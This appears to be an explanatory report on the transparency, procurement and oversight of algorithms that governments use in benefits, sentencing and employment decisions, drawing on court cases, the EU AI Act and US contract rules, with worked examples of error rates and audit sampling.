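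The court found a strong public interest in checking whether the program followed the rules, because an error could deprive many vulnerable households of help. It found the government's interest weaker, because copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their investment, whereas the state had created BOSCO to perform a public duty and was not competing in a market. The court suggested that the government could reduce any remaining risk by having Civio agree to keep the code confidential or use it only for limited purposes.

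Spain's National Cryptologic Centre had advised that disclosing source code makes the weaknesses of any program more serious. The Supreme Court accepted that this risk existed, but reasoned that upholding an objection that applies to every program would end all access to code. The lower court had never weighed the risk against the public interest. The Supreme Court added that disclosure can also improve security, because outsiders may find weaknesses early, and that the government had itself published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app.

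The court also found that the functional documents were not enough. A specification can correctly include the rule that people on the minimum pension qualify regardless of income, and a programmer can still forget to code it. Civio found errors without seeing the code, so partial disclosure was useful, but Civio could not establish whether there were more.

Civio won the case, but it wrote in its management report for 2025 that it still did not have the code at the end of the year. It listed enforcement of the ruling among its goals for 2026. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Civio was preparing requests about other public algorithms, including ones used in social security and employment services, and planned to document the arguments that agencies use to refuse.

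### Why BOSCO may not help against a vendor

The state owned BOSCO, so no company stood to lose a trade secret. Spanish law has a separate exception for economic and commercial interests, which the government did not rely on but a vendor almost certainly would. Unlike the state with BOSCO, a company that sells the same fraud model to ten authorities needs to recover its investment on the market. Even a law that favours openness may protect such a company. For example, Swiss public bodies must publish the code of software developed by or for them unless third-party rights or security concerns prevent it, according to the technology news site It's FOSS.

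BOSCO also decided eligibility itself instead of advising a person who then decided. Spain's data protection authority had classed its results as automated decisions in 2024. The Supreme Court gave weight to this and to the lack of reasons for the results, which left applicants with little to challenge. A case handler who checks the evidence and explains a refusal fills part of that gap. But the judgment also refers to programs that "determine or condition" people's rights and to partly automated decisions, so a later court could extend its reasoning to systems that only advise.

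The information an investigator needs also depends on the kind of software. Programmers wrote BOSCO's rules by hand, so a lawyer and a programmer can compare its code with the regulations. A machine-learning tool's code may only describe how to train and run the model, and would not show whether the model treats a group unfairly. To check that, an investigator would need the model's weights and a way to test the model.

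European courts have taken different approaches to public code. FSFE describes a Dutch case in which a volunteer was refused the code of an app that shows parliamentary debates. The app made no decisions about people, so the strongest argument for disclosure in the BOSCO case did not apply.

### A secret score in a Wisconsin court

The American case *State v. Loomis* is closer to a case handler's situation, because a person made the decision with a score as advice. In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including trying to flee the police. The judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, which rated Loomis a high risk for reoffending, and sentenced him to six years in prison. The vendor, Northpointe, considered its method a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could find out how it had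 calculated the scores.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016. Loomis could check the questionnaire answers and public records used to calculate the scores, and the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The court ruled that judges may consider COMPAS scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that they must give other reasons that support the sentence. Every report with COMPAS scores must include written warnings that the vendor has not disclosed how it weighs the factors, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, that some studies suggest racial bias, and that nobody has validated the tool on people in Wisconsin.

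Requiring independent reasons is sound, because a sentence that would be justified without the score does not depend on a secret. But a judge who has already seen a high score may find other evidence more convincing because of it.

The warnings are less useful because the judge learns from them that the score may be wrong, but not how often or for whom. A benefits case handler who knows that flags are right 24 times in 100 can take this into account, but a judge told only that some studies suggest bias has to guess how much to discount the score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote separately that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a problem in the case.

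### The Houston teachers

In 2017, a federal court in Texas was less willing to accept secrecy. The Houston school district paid the software company SAS to calculate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and used low scores as a reason to end teachers' employment. SAS kept its method secret. The district did not check the scores and conceded that teachers could not independently verify them. The method compared teachers with one another, so correcting one teacher's score could change everyone else's, and the district would not promptly correct mistakes.

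The teachers' union sued. The judge rejected some of its claims, including one of unequal treatment, but let it proceed with the claim that the district had denied teachers due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. Teachers who could lose their jobs over a score had no meaningful way to check that it was correct. The judge did not think this gave them a right to the company's secrets. He reasoned that if a secret algorithm makes a fair procedure impossible, the remedy is to overturn the policy. The two sides settled before trial, and the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify them.

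The two American cases had different results partly because their facts differed. Loomis could check his inputs, and the court found other support for his sentence. The Houston teachers could not effectively check their scores, which the district had treated as important evidence. Similarly, a benefit claimant who cannot verify a fraud score would have a stronger case if the authority refused the benefit because of that score than if it refused because the case handler found an undeclared bank account.

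Later American rulings on secret software have mostly concerned evidence in criminal trials, with differing results. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court gave a murder defendant's experts access to the source code of a DNA analysis program, under an order to keep it confidential. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court upheld a conviction although the defendant had not seen the code of the same program. Criminal defendants generally have stronger rights to test evidence than benefit claimants do, so claimants cannot assume that courts would give their experts similar access.

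### Testing the vendors' reasons

A vendor may have spent years developing a model, and a competitor that obtained the weights could offer much the same product without doing that work. Nobody can make the weights secret again once they are published. These are good reasons not to put the weights online. They are much weaker reasons for withholding the weights from an auditor who cannot pass them on, or for withholding error rates, which would not help anyone build a copy. They are also weaker if the authority paid for the development or supplied the training data. An authority should not accept secrecy for a complicated model if a readable one, of the kind Rudin recommends, would work as well.

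Vendors and authorities also argue that people will manipulate the system if they know how it works. In the benefits model worked out by hand earlier, late reports raise a claimant's risk. A claimant who learns this may start reporting changes on time, which is what the office wants. But a claimant who learns that address changes also raise the risk may hide a move, which could lead to a wrong payment. A fraudster who knew the weights and the threshold could even calculate that an employee with one address change and one late report would stay below the 10 per cent line.

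The risk of manipulation is therefore real for tools that select cases for checking, though an authority can reduce it by also checking some claims at random. The risk does not arise in the same way when the criteria are the legal conditions themselves, as in BOSCO, because a person who meets them is entitled to the benefit. This argument for secrecy also has little to do with the vendor's commercial interests, so the authority should make it in its own name and explain which details would help people cheat.

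Security is a reason to remove passwords and network details before sharing code, and to limit who receives code connected to sensitive databases. A vendor that cites security as a reason to withhold information should identify the weakness that disclosure would expose, in confidence if necessary. It could hardly cite security to withhold a list of inputs or a table of test results.

### Disclosure short of publication

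An outside expert can examine the tool under a duty of confidentiality and report the conclusions without the details. The Spanish court suggested similar conditions for Civio, and the New Jersey court imposed them on the defence experts. Such an examination is the best way to find a fault in the code itself. The expert must be able to run the program as well as read it, and to choose the questions without the vendor's approval. The claimant still has to trust someone else's conclusion. Someone with a small benefit at stake can rarely afford an expert, so an authority or regulator would usually have to pay for one.

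Test access lets outsiders run made-up cases through the tool and study the results without needing its code. To look for the widow's problem in BOSCO, a tester could enter an invented widow on a minimum pension with an income above the limit and see whether the program refused her. Testers can also change one fact at a time, such as sex or nationality, to look for discrimination. However, they find only the faults they think to test for, and can easily miss rare combinations of facts.

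Test access can reveal more than the vendor intends if the tool shows exact scores. The small benefits model has three weights and a starting value of −4. A tester who knew that it was a logistic regression could recover the whole formula with four made-up claims:

- With every input at zero, the risk is 1.8 per cent, which corresponds to a z of −4.
- With one address change, the risk is 4.3 per cent and z is −3.1, so the weight of an address change is 0.9.
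- With one late report, the risk is 2.9 per cent and z is −3.5, so the weight is 0.5.
- With self-employment, the risk is 5.7 per cent and z is −2.8, so the weight is 1.2.

A larger model would take many more tests to copy. The vendor can make copying harder by limiting the number of tests, showing only whether the tool flags each case, or requiring testers to sign a confidentiality agreement. A confidentiality agreement is better for a serious audit, because a tester who sees only flags cannot tell whether nationality moved a score from 11 to 60 per cent.

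The vendor or authority can also publish the tool's performance without its code, which is the most useful form of disclosure for case handlers. The publication should give the number of correct flags, incorrect flags and missed cases for each group large enough to measure, and state where and when the tool was tested. Someone other than the vendor should check these figures. Wisconsin's judges would have learned more from error rates for local defendants than from a warning that nobody had measured them. But performance figures cannot show a claimant whether the tool was wrong about her.

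If a vendor refuses all of these arrangements, the authority can still use the tool to choose files for closer study, provided it has tested the results on its own cases. But it should not let case handlers treat the output as evidence against anyone. France's constitutional court has set a similar limit on fully automated decisions.

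## What a public buyer can require of a vendor

An authority can usually get more information from a vendor before it signs the contract than afterwards. A bidder that refuses to disclose its error rates may lose the sale to one that agrees. Once staff depend on the tool, the vendor can refuse a request for test results if the contract does not mention them. The authority therefore has to work out in advance what its case handlers and reviewers will need to know, and which company has that information.

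### How a warning gets lost

Suppose a benefits office buys a tool that scores claims for risk of error and summarises the letters in each file. A developer trains the general-purpose language model that writes the summaries, and a cloud host runs it. An integrator, the company that sells the finished tool, writes the prompts, builds the risk score from the office's old claims and designs the screen.

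In testing, the developer finds that the model leaves out more when it summarises letters in Polish, and reports this in a long technical document for engineers. The cloud host's catalogue lists the model's name, price and maximum text length, but not this weakness. The integrator picks the model from the catalogue, tests it on English letters and gives the office a single figure, 95 per cent accuracy, which the office puts on a training slide. Months later, a case handler reads the summary of a letter in Polish and has no reason to doubt it.

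The companies in this example left out a warning about Polish without lying, because each passed on only what the next one needed to buy or install the tool. Other facts can get lost in the same way. The host may know which version of the model wrote a summary, and the integrator knows which prompts it tried and abandoned. It is also hard to get complaints back to the developer. A case handler who notices bad summaries can tell the office, but the office has no contract with the developer, which is the only company that can retrain the model.

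### What the EU AI Act makes suppliers hand over

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give integrators, the companies that build on their models, enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. This documentation must cover at least the tasks the model is meant for, the formats it accepts and the type and origin of its training data, but it need not include error rates for particular tasks. A developer could therefore argue that it had complied without mentioning how its model handles Polish letters. Developers must also keep fuller technical documentation, which regulators can request. Article 53 does not oblige integrators to pass the documentation they receive on to the benefits office.

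Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. This information, too, goes to the provider and not to the authority. But the authority can itself become a provider under Article 25, for example if it starts using a general chatbot to assess who qualifies for a benefit. It then takes on the provider's duties, and the chatbot's original provider must cooperate unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

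Article 13 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring information for the case handler. The provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances that create risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The instructions must also help the deployer interpret the output, but the deployer is the authority, not the individual case handler. Article 26 requires the authority to assign oversight to people with the right training, but no one is required to show those people the instructions. They may never see the error rates unless the authority includes them in the training or displays them on the screen.

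Under Article 78, regulators must keep confidential the trade secrets and source code they obtain. This weakens a vendor's case for refusing a regulator access, but it also means the regulator can't share most of what it learns. A claimant might hear that the regulator found a fault without being able to examine the code.

Articles 13 and 25 of the EU AI Act will not bind most vendors of benefit tools until December 2027, when the high-risk duties begin to apply. But an authority can already use a contract to demand the information these articles require.

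### The European and American contract texts

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a template that authorities can attach to a contract. Inside Privacy's *EU’s Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* notes that authorities do not have to use them, but a vendor that signs them has to comply. The template marks some clauses as optional. An authority can also use it for a simple scorecard that does not count as AI under the EU AI Act.

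The template improves on the Act most by requiring the vendor to give the buying authority the technical documentation on delivery. The Act mainly requires vendors to prepare it for regulators. The documentation must include test reports, accuracy for specific groups, and any ready-made models from other companies and how the vendor used them. The benefits office would at least learn which language model its tool uses, and could ask how well that model handles Polish.

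The White House budget office (OMB) sets purchasing rules for US federal agencies. Its *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) lists terms that agencies must include in AI contracts and others that are only encouraged. It does not bind the state and county offices that decide many American benefit claims, and it exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors.

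The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has since added a contract clause for language models, which took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause expressly covers AI in document and productivity tools. It would not cover a risk score from a logistic regression, so an agency buying such a tool has to rely on the OMB memorandum.

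### Testing and audit

The European clauses require the vendor to test the system before delivery, in the authority's own environment if the authority asks. They also let the authority audit the vendor once a year and after any substantial modification. The authority can send an independent auditor, interview the vendor's staff and publish the conclusions. It must pay the auditor, and must also pay the vendor a reasonable fee unless the audit finds that the vendor broke its obligations. A small authority may therefore be unable to afford an audit.

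The American memorandum is stricter about who controls the test. Contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, and the agency must use data it has defined itself. The vendor should not have access to these data, because it could adjust the tool to do well on them. Contracts also must not stop an agency from disclosing test results "internally", so the agency can give error rates to its case handlers. However, the memorandum does not rule out a term that forbids publishing them.

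### Explanations and logs

The European template has an optional clause on explanations. If the authority includes it, the vendor must help the authority explain the system's role in a decision, supply the technical information needed and let the authority pass that information to the affected person. A further option extends the duty to source code and training data. Authorities that owe claimants an explanation should include the basic clause. The extension will probably cost more, and few claimants would use it. The OMB memorandum only encourages agencies to obtain documentation that supports explanations.

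The European clauses require automatic logs, but the vendor need not hand over the logs it controls until the contract ends. A claimant who appeals in the second year of a five-year contract cannot wait that long, though the clauses also offer real-time access as an option. The logs must also record events that could reveal risks or lead to a substantial modification, but these may not include what the case handler saw. An authority should therefore list the entries it wants for every claim: the inputs, the output, the version, when the case handler opened the result, and the decision.

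GSA's clause requires vendors to provide a summary of certain steps the system records, such as the sources it retrieved. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), the clause warns that this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". A reviewer can still use it to check whether the system opened a particular letter.

### Data and exit

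Under the European clauses, the authority owns the data it supplies, including any versions that the vendor has cleaned or labelled. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the vendor may use these data only to perform the contract. It must return them in a common file format and destroy its copies on request. But the clauses do not settle who owns a model trained on the data, so the benefits office could leave the vendor, take all its old claims records with it, and still have to pay another company to build a new risk score from them.

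The OMB memorandum requires agencies to include protections against dependence on one vendor, such as portable models and rights to code and models produced under the contract. Contracts must also permanently prohibit vendors from using an agency's non-public data to train commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent.

When a contract ends, GSA's clause requires the vendor to delete government data, including model weights adapted with those data, and to document the deletion. This protects claimants' privacy, but if a claimant challenges a flag after the office has changed vendors, nobody may be able to run the old model again. The office should obtain an archived copy of the model, or have a third party hold one, before it lets the vendor delete anything.

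### When the model changes

An update can make last year's test results useless. In the small benefits model from earlier, an employee with one address change and one late report has a risk of about 7 per cent, below the 10 per cent threshold for a flag. If the vendor retrains the model and the starting value rises from −4 to −3.5, the same employee has a risk of about 11 per cent and gets a flag, although nothing about the claim has changed.

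Suppose that after the update, the tool wrongly flags 1,920 correct claims in every 10,000 claims, up from 960, and finds no more errors than before. Only about 14 in 100 flags are now right, but the case handler's screen still shows 24 in 100 because nobody has told the office to test again.

The integrator may not control when an update happens either. Zava gives the example of a Claude model that Anthropic retired on 30 November 2026, 61 days after it notified developers. A vendor whose tool depended on that model had two months to move to another one, and its customers had only the remaining time to test the result. A new language model can summarise the same letter differently even if the integrator doesn't change the prompt.

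The European clauses are weak on this point. The vendor must update its documentation and reassess the system after a "substantial modification", which means an unplanned change that affects compliance with the clauses, or one that alters the system's intended purpose. A vendor could easily conclude that a new starting value was not a substantial modification. The clauses also do not require the vendor to warn the authority in advance. The American memorandum's provisions on this are optional. In it, OMB encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards, or that the vendor return to the old one if it fails, and asks them to consider requiring notice of new features.

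*GSA Proposes New AI Rules for Government Contractors*, from OrangeSlices AI, reports that GSA asked for comments on model changes that affect decisions while the contractor stays the same. Under the final clause, a vendor that identifies a material change that makes the system less accurate or weakens its safeguards must report it within seven days. By then, case handlers may already have used the new version. Before replacing a model, the vendor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency test the new model alongside the old one, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If another company retires the model, the vendor must pass on the notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide early access.

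An authority writing its own contract can require notice before the vendor changes the language model. An earlier draft of a US General Services Administration (GSA) clause required 30 days' written notice before a vendor added or replaced a model, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The authority could also name the exact version in the contract and forbid changes without its prior written approval.

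Notice of a new version is of little use to an authority that has no cases to test it on. The benefits office could keep 500 closed claims, chosen at random and carefully checked, and run them through the old and new versions. About 480 of these claims would be correct, so a doubling of wrong flags from 48 to 96 would be obvious. But only about 20 would contain errors, so a fall in the detection rate from 75 to 60 per cent would mean three more missed claims, which could be chance. The office should therefore add a separate set of claims with known errors. To test the summaries, it needs old letters and, for each one, a list of the facts that a good summary must include.

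### Buyers with little bargaining power

Even GSA, one of the largest buyers in the world, had to compromise on what it required of AI vendors. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* describes a March 2026 draft that made the main contractor responsible for every AI service provider in its supply chain. After industry objected, GSA revised the draft in June and added a trade secret exception to the documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). In the final clause, the duties pass only to subcontractors that handle government data. A developer whose model runs entirely on another company's servers may never handle that data, so the clause may not cover the company that knows most about the model.

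Some of the industry's objections were reasonable. BSA, a software industry group, argued that companies that only provide someone else's model as a service would probably be unable to comply. Such a company cannot hand over training records it has never seen. Strict terms may also discourage bidders. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that the Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, said parts of the final clause could still make it harder for companies to enter the public market.

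A town council has far less influence over a developer than the US General Services Administration (GSA) does. It may be able to use a general-purpose model only under standard click-through terms, which may let the developer change the model at any time. GSA's clause overrides such terms where they conflict with it, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), but a developer has little reason to accept the same condition from one council.

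The council can still negotiate with the integrator, which wants its business. It can buy together with other councils, or make disclosure a condition of the tender so that every bidder has to include the cost in its bid. If the integrator cannot promise that the model will stay the same, it can promise to let the council suspend the tool or end the contract without penalty when the model changes. The integrator could also use a model with openly available weights and keep a fixed copy that nobody else can alter or retire. But the council would then depend on the integrator to run and secure the model, and the EU AI Act exempts many openly licensed models from the documentation duties in Article 53.

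If the council can win only two terms, it should choose advance notice of changes to the tool and the right to test it on the council's own closed claims. The council can then measure the error rates itself, even if the vendor discloses little else.

### A disclosure schedule for a benefit-risk tool

The European template has blank annexes for the required accuracy and for the measures that will make the system transparent and allow human oversight. An authority that signs without filling them in has agreed to very little on these subjects. For the tool that scores claims and summarises letters, the office could attach this schedule:

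| Item | Recipient | Public or confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the tool, and a statement that a high score is no ground for refusal | Case handlers, claimants, reviewers | Public |
| Names of the integrator, cloud host and language model, with the version in use | Authority, reviewers | Public |
| Inputs to the score and the source of each | Case handlers, claimants | Public |
| Error rates, overall and by group, with the version and test date | Case handlers, reviewers | Public |
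| Kinds of claim and letter that nobody has tested | Case handlers, reviewers | Public |
| Prompt for the summaries | Case handlers, reviewers | Public |
| Score, recorded inputs and summary for one claim | Case handler, that claimant, reviewers | Confidential: personal data |
| Log for one claim | Reviewers, and that claimant on appeal | Confidential: personal data |
| Threshold for a flag | Case handlers, reviewers | Confidential while in use |
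| Weights and source code | Independent auditor, regulator, court | Confidential: trade secret |
| Notice of a new version, with the vendor's test results | Project team, then case handlers before launch | Confidential until launch |
| The office's own test claims | The office's testers, but not the vendor | Confidential |

Some of these choices are debatable. Publishing the inputs might lead a few claimants to hide a move, which is one reason to keep the weights and threshold confidential. The prompt is public because a claimant can gain little from knowing how the tool summarises letters. If the prompt also included instructions to look for signs of fraud, the office would have a better reason to show those only to case handlers and reviewers.

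The schedule also needs deadlines. The vendor could supply the error rates with its bid, the log within five working days of a request, and notice of a new version 30 days before launch. The integrator should have to get what it needs from the developer and the host before it signs, because the office cannot demand it from them later. In the Polish letter example, the integrator would have had to list every language other than English as untested. The case handler would then have known to get the letter translated before relying on the summary.

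## Monitoring and outside review of tools in use

A contract can give an authority the right to test a tool and log its use, but someone still has to run the tests and read the logs. Many laws and policies rely mainly on the case handler to catch mistakes in individual decisions. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that this reliance is misplaced and that the authority should have to prove that its tool and its oversight work.

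### Green's case against human oversight

Green collected 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He compared these demands with research on how people use algorithmic advice.

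His first finding is that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. A restriction on solely automated decisions has no effect where a person already signs them. Officials with discretion often use it badly. Several American studies found that judges overrode recommendations to release defendants and were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. The "meaningful" policies rely on officials to understand the tool and weigh everything else in the file, but explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. Authorities also tend to buy a tool because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge when it is wrong, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

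The second finding is that oversight requirements make faulty tools look acceptable and shift the blame to the people using them. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies behind the software also blamed the officers, although the chief had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green thinks the people who chose such a system should answer for it. He argues that the authority should improve or stop using a tool that needs frequent overrides to be safe.

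He proposes two steps before an authority may use a tool in high-stakes decisions. First, the authority must justify the tool in writing, with evidence that the tool is accurate and fair, that the decision is suitable for it, and that staff decide better with it than without it. The evidence on staff would come from experiments, initially with members of the public and then with practitioners. Where a decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is unreliable, people should decide alone. Second, the public or an elected body must approve the written case. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has such a rule for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use until the council has discussed their report in public and voted.

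Some later evidence is more favourable to human oversight than Green's survey. In the randomised Colorado trial, child-protection teams with a score did better than teams without one, and the researchers estimated that they also did better than the algorithm would have alone. Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is therefore too general. But the trial supports his remedy, because nobody could have predicted from the tool's accuracy that teams would benefit without following the score, and finding out required testing the team and the tool together.

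A town council can hardly run the two rounds of experiments Green proposes on a tool that sorts its housing applications, and while it waits, staff will go on making mistakes without help. The UK borders inspector's findings on asylum casework showed that unaided decisions are not a safe default. Green eases the problem by limiting the duty to high-stakes uses, and several councils could share one study. But experiments with members of the public may not predict how officials behave, since the two groups responded differently to algorithmic advice in the Dutch school-board experiments.

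Authorities that approve a tool before use also cannot know how it will perform three years later. Vendors change models, staff get used to the tool, and its effects can fade, as they did in one of the American child-protection studies. Green accepts that authorities must keep monitoring how staff use a tool after adopting it.

### What to record in each case

To find out whether oversight works, the authority has to know what the case handler thought before and after seeing the advice. For the self-employed claimant with a risk score of 38 per cent, the record could look like this:

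| Entry | Example | Use to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Tool version | 3.2, installed on 4 May | Shows which test results apply |
| Inputs | Two address changes, one late report, self-employed | Reveals wrong or outdated facts |
| Own assessment | 10.05: declared earnings match the bank statements | Gives the case handler's view without the score |
| Output | 38 per cent, flagged | Identifies the advice |
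| Time viewed | 10.12 | Confirms that the assessment came first |
| Decision and reason | 10.40: no change, because one "move" is a corrected street name | Explains why the case handler departed from the advice |

The case handler should record a reason when following the advice, as well as when rejecting it. "I agree with the score" is not enough because it adds no evidence about the claim. Once someone has established the right answers in a sample of cases, the authority can use these records to estimate how often staff accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. These two rates determine whether review reduces errors.

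The EU AI Act requires only part of this record. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically, so that the provider and the authority can identify risks and monitor the system. It sets minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must identify the people who verified the results. A benefit tool's log could therefore comply without recording anything about the case handler's reasoning. The oversight requirements in Article 14 concern the tool's design, and an authority cannot tell from the design whether staff ever question the output.

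Article 26 requires the authority to monitor the tool in use and to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A dispute over a benefit can easily last longer, so the authority should keep the logs until every deadline for a challenge has passed and any open case has closed.

### Random checks and their limits

Suppose the benefits office picks 200 decided claims at random each year. An experienced colleague decides each one again without seeing the score or the first decision, and finds that 10 of the original decisions, or 5 per cent, were wrong. Another sample would probably have given a slightly different figure. The usual approximation for a 95 per cent interval is:

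p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the error rate in the sample and n is the number of checks. With p = 0.05 and n = 200, the second part is about 0.03, so the true rate is probably between 2 and 8 per cent. With 800 checks the interval would be about 3.5 to 6.5 per cent, so halving the uncertainty takes four times as many checks. The size of the whole caseload hardly matters, so it is less of a problem that the Home Office checked a small share of asylum summaries than that we don't know how it picked them.

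Differences in error rates are harder to detect in small groups. If 20 of the 200 claims come from people in temporary accommodation, the office would expect one wrong decision among them at an error rate of 5 per cent and two at 10 per cent. But if the group's true rate were 10 per cent, there would still be a 39 per cent chance of finding one error or none, and if it were 5 per cent, there would be a 26 per cent chance of finding two or more. Twenty checks are therefore too few to show whether the group's error rate is double that of other claimants. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a difference, the office would need about 430 claims from the group and as many from other claimants. It could check extra claims from small groups and give those claims less weight when it calculates the overall rate.

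Random checks also produce few cases in which the tool was badly wrong, so the office learns little from them about how staff react to bad advice. To test this, it can take 50 closed claims that experts have examined, attach a wrong flag or a summary with an important omission to each, and put them in the ordinary queue. If case handlers catch 20 of the 50 faults, the detection rate is 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 26 to 54 per cent. Airports test baggage screeners similarly by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

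The office must make sure that no planted case leads to a letter or payment, and should tell staff in advance that such cases exist. The method measures only the faults that testers think to plant. Staff may also recognise an old claim, or become more careful for a few weeks after hearing about the exercise.

One group may be flagged more often than another because its claims contain more errors, because the tool is less accurate for it, or both. The office should therefore compare how often each group is flagged, how often those flags are right, what share of correct claims the tool flags and what share of errors it misses. To measure missed errors, the office needs the random checks of unflagged claims. It also needs to know who belongs to which group, and many authorities do not hold that information for enough people.

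### When the log becomes a file on the case handler

A log that times every click also records an employee's working day in detail. A manager could use it to rank staff by speed or by how often they override the tool. Fear of how supervisors would react was one of the pressures on the Polish job-centre staff who almost never changed a profile. Case handlers who expect to be ranked will learn to write reasons that look safe, and may check the score before entering what should be an independent assessment.

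Ranking case handlers by their error rates would often be meaningless. A case handler who wrongly decides two out of 20 checked claims may be no worse than a colleague who wrongly decides one, because 20 claims are too few to distinguish a real difference from chance. A group of 20 claimants is likewise too small to reveal a doubled error rate.

The records need to identify who made each decision, because a reviewer may need to ask that person about it, but the authority can limit who sees the names. The monitoring team would see records without names and report results for whole offices. Only someone reviewing a particular decision or investigating suspected misconduct could look up who made it. Staff representatives should agree to these rules before the logging starts. If the authority used AI to evaluate staff from their logs, that tool could itself be high-risk under the EU AI Act, which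 lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance.

### Registers

Outsiders need to know that a tool exists before they can ask about it. An algorithm register, a public list in which authorities describe their tools, is usually the first place a journalist or a claimant's adviser would look.

The UK government requires its central departments to publish records of tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact directly with the public. This is government policy, not a statutory requirement, and departments were slow to comply. In March 2025 the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the House of Commons, reported that the register of these records contained only 33 in January 2025. The register has grown since then.

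The Department for Work and Pensions has used a model to assess requests for Universal Credit advances since the early 2020s, and the model was added to the register in December 2025. The entry, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the tool's purpose, the role of staff and the kind of model, and gives "N/A" under "required training". The department withheld how often it uses the model, the version, the architecture and nearly everything about the training data, citing the law enforcement exemption in freedom of information law. Some of these details might help a fraudster, but the version number seems less likely to, and without it outsiders cannot tell whether published test results apply to the model now in use.

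The Dutch national register, launched in December 2022, also takes entries from municipalities and other public bodies. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, the national audit office, asked central government organisations about their use of AI. They reported 433 systems that they were using or trying out. Only about 5 per cent of these were in the register, a gap that nobody could have discovered from the register alone. For more than half of the systems, the organisation had not assessed the risks. The auditors had to rely on what the organisations told them, so the actual number of systems may have been higher.

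The EU AI Act will add a European database in which, under Article 49, providers must register most high-risk systems listed in Annex III and public authorities must register their use of them. Anyone will be able to look up a benefit-fraud tool, for example. Tools for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a non-public section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read, so asylum applicants and their lawyers will not be able to consult it.

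### Assessments before use

Article 27 of the EU AI Act comes closer to Green's first step. Before a public body uses most kinds of high-risk system for the first time, it must assess the effect on fundamental rights. It has to describe:

- the process in which it will use the system, for how long and how often
- the groups of people likely to be affected and the harm they might suffer
- the human oversight
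- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The authority sends the results of its assessment to the regulator, and a summary goes into the database. But the authority only has to describe its human oversight, not show that it works, and nobody has to approve the assessment. The assessment duty does not apply until December 2027.

Canada's federal government has used a similar approach for longer. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which also covers tools that only advise, a department answers a questionnaire about the tool, the data and the people affected. The score places the tool on one of four levels, from level I for decisions with minor, easily reversed effects to level IV for decisions with very serious and lasting effects. Tools at the higher levels need outside expert review, fuller explanations to the people affected and approval from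 more senior officials. Green notes that a human must make the final decision at the top two levels.

Because the duties increase with the score, a tool that sorts routine letters is spared the scrutiny that a tool for deportation cases needs. However, the department fills in the questionnaire itself and has less work to do if the score is low, so it may be tempted to give answers that lower the score. Publishing the completed questionnaire limits this temptation because outsiders can dispute the answers. But if a department does not think its tool counts as automated decision-making, it makes no assessment for outsiders to dispute. Green's criticism also applies to the top levels, where the human decision is meant to be a safeguard but the directive requires no evidence that people improve on the tool.

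### What auditors found

National audit offices can check these descriptions against an authority's records, because the law usually gives them access. In May 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit published an examination of nine algorithms, some simple and some complex, that the Dutch government was using. The auditors checked each against basic requirements for governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT security, and also considered ethical questions. Three of the nine algorithms met the requirements.

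The audit found that the police had not checked for bias in a system that predicts where and when crime is likely. Two organisations, one of which used its algorithm to check the quality of passport photographs, had outsourced development without agreeing with the supplier who was responsible for what. In other cases too many people had access to the system or its data. These are failures of management, and an auditor can find them without reading the code. The audit did not measure how many individual decisions the algorithms had got wrong, so an algorithm that met all the requirements could still have given bad advice.

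Financial auditors start from the level of fraud and error in payments. DWP estimates this by checking random samples of claims, and the six benefits it sampled for 2025–26 account for 91 per cent of its benefit spending. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), overpayments made up 8.5 per cent of Universal Credit spending in 2025–26, down from 9.7 per cent the year before. Because no model selects the sampled claims, the estimates are a useful check on any assertion that a model has reduced fraud. But auditors cannot tell from them what caused a fall, since DWP changed many of its controls in the same years.

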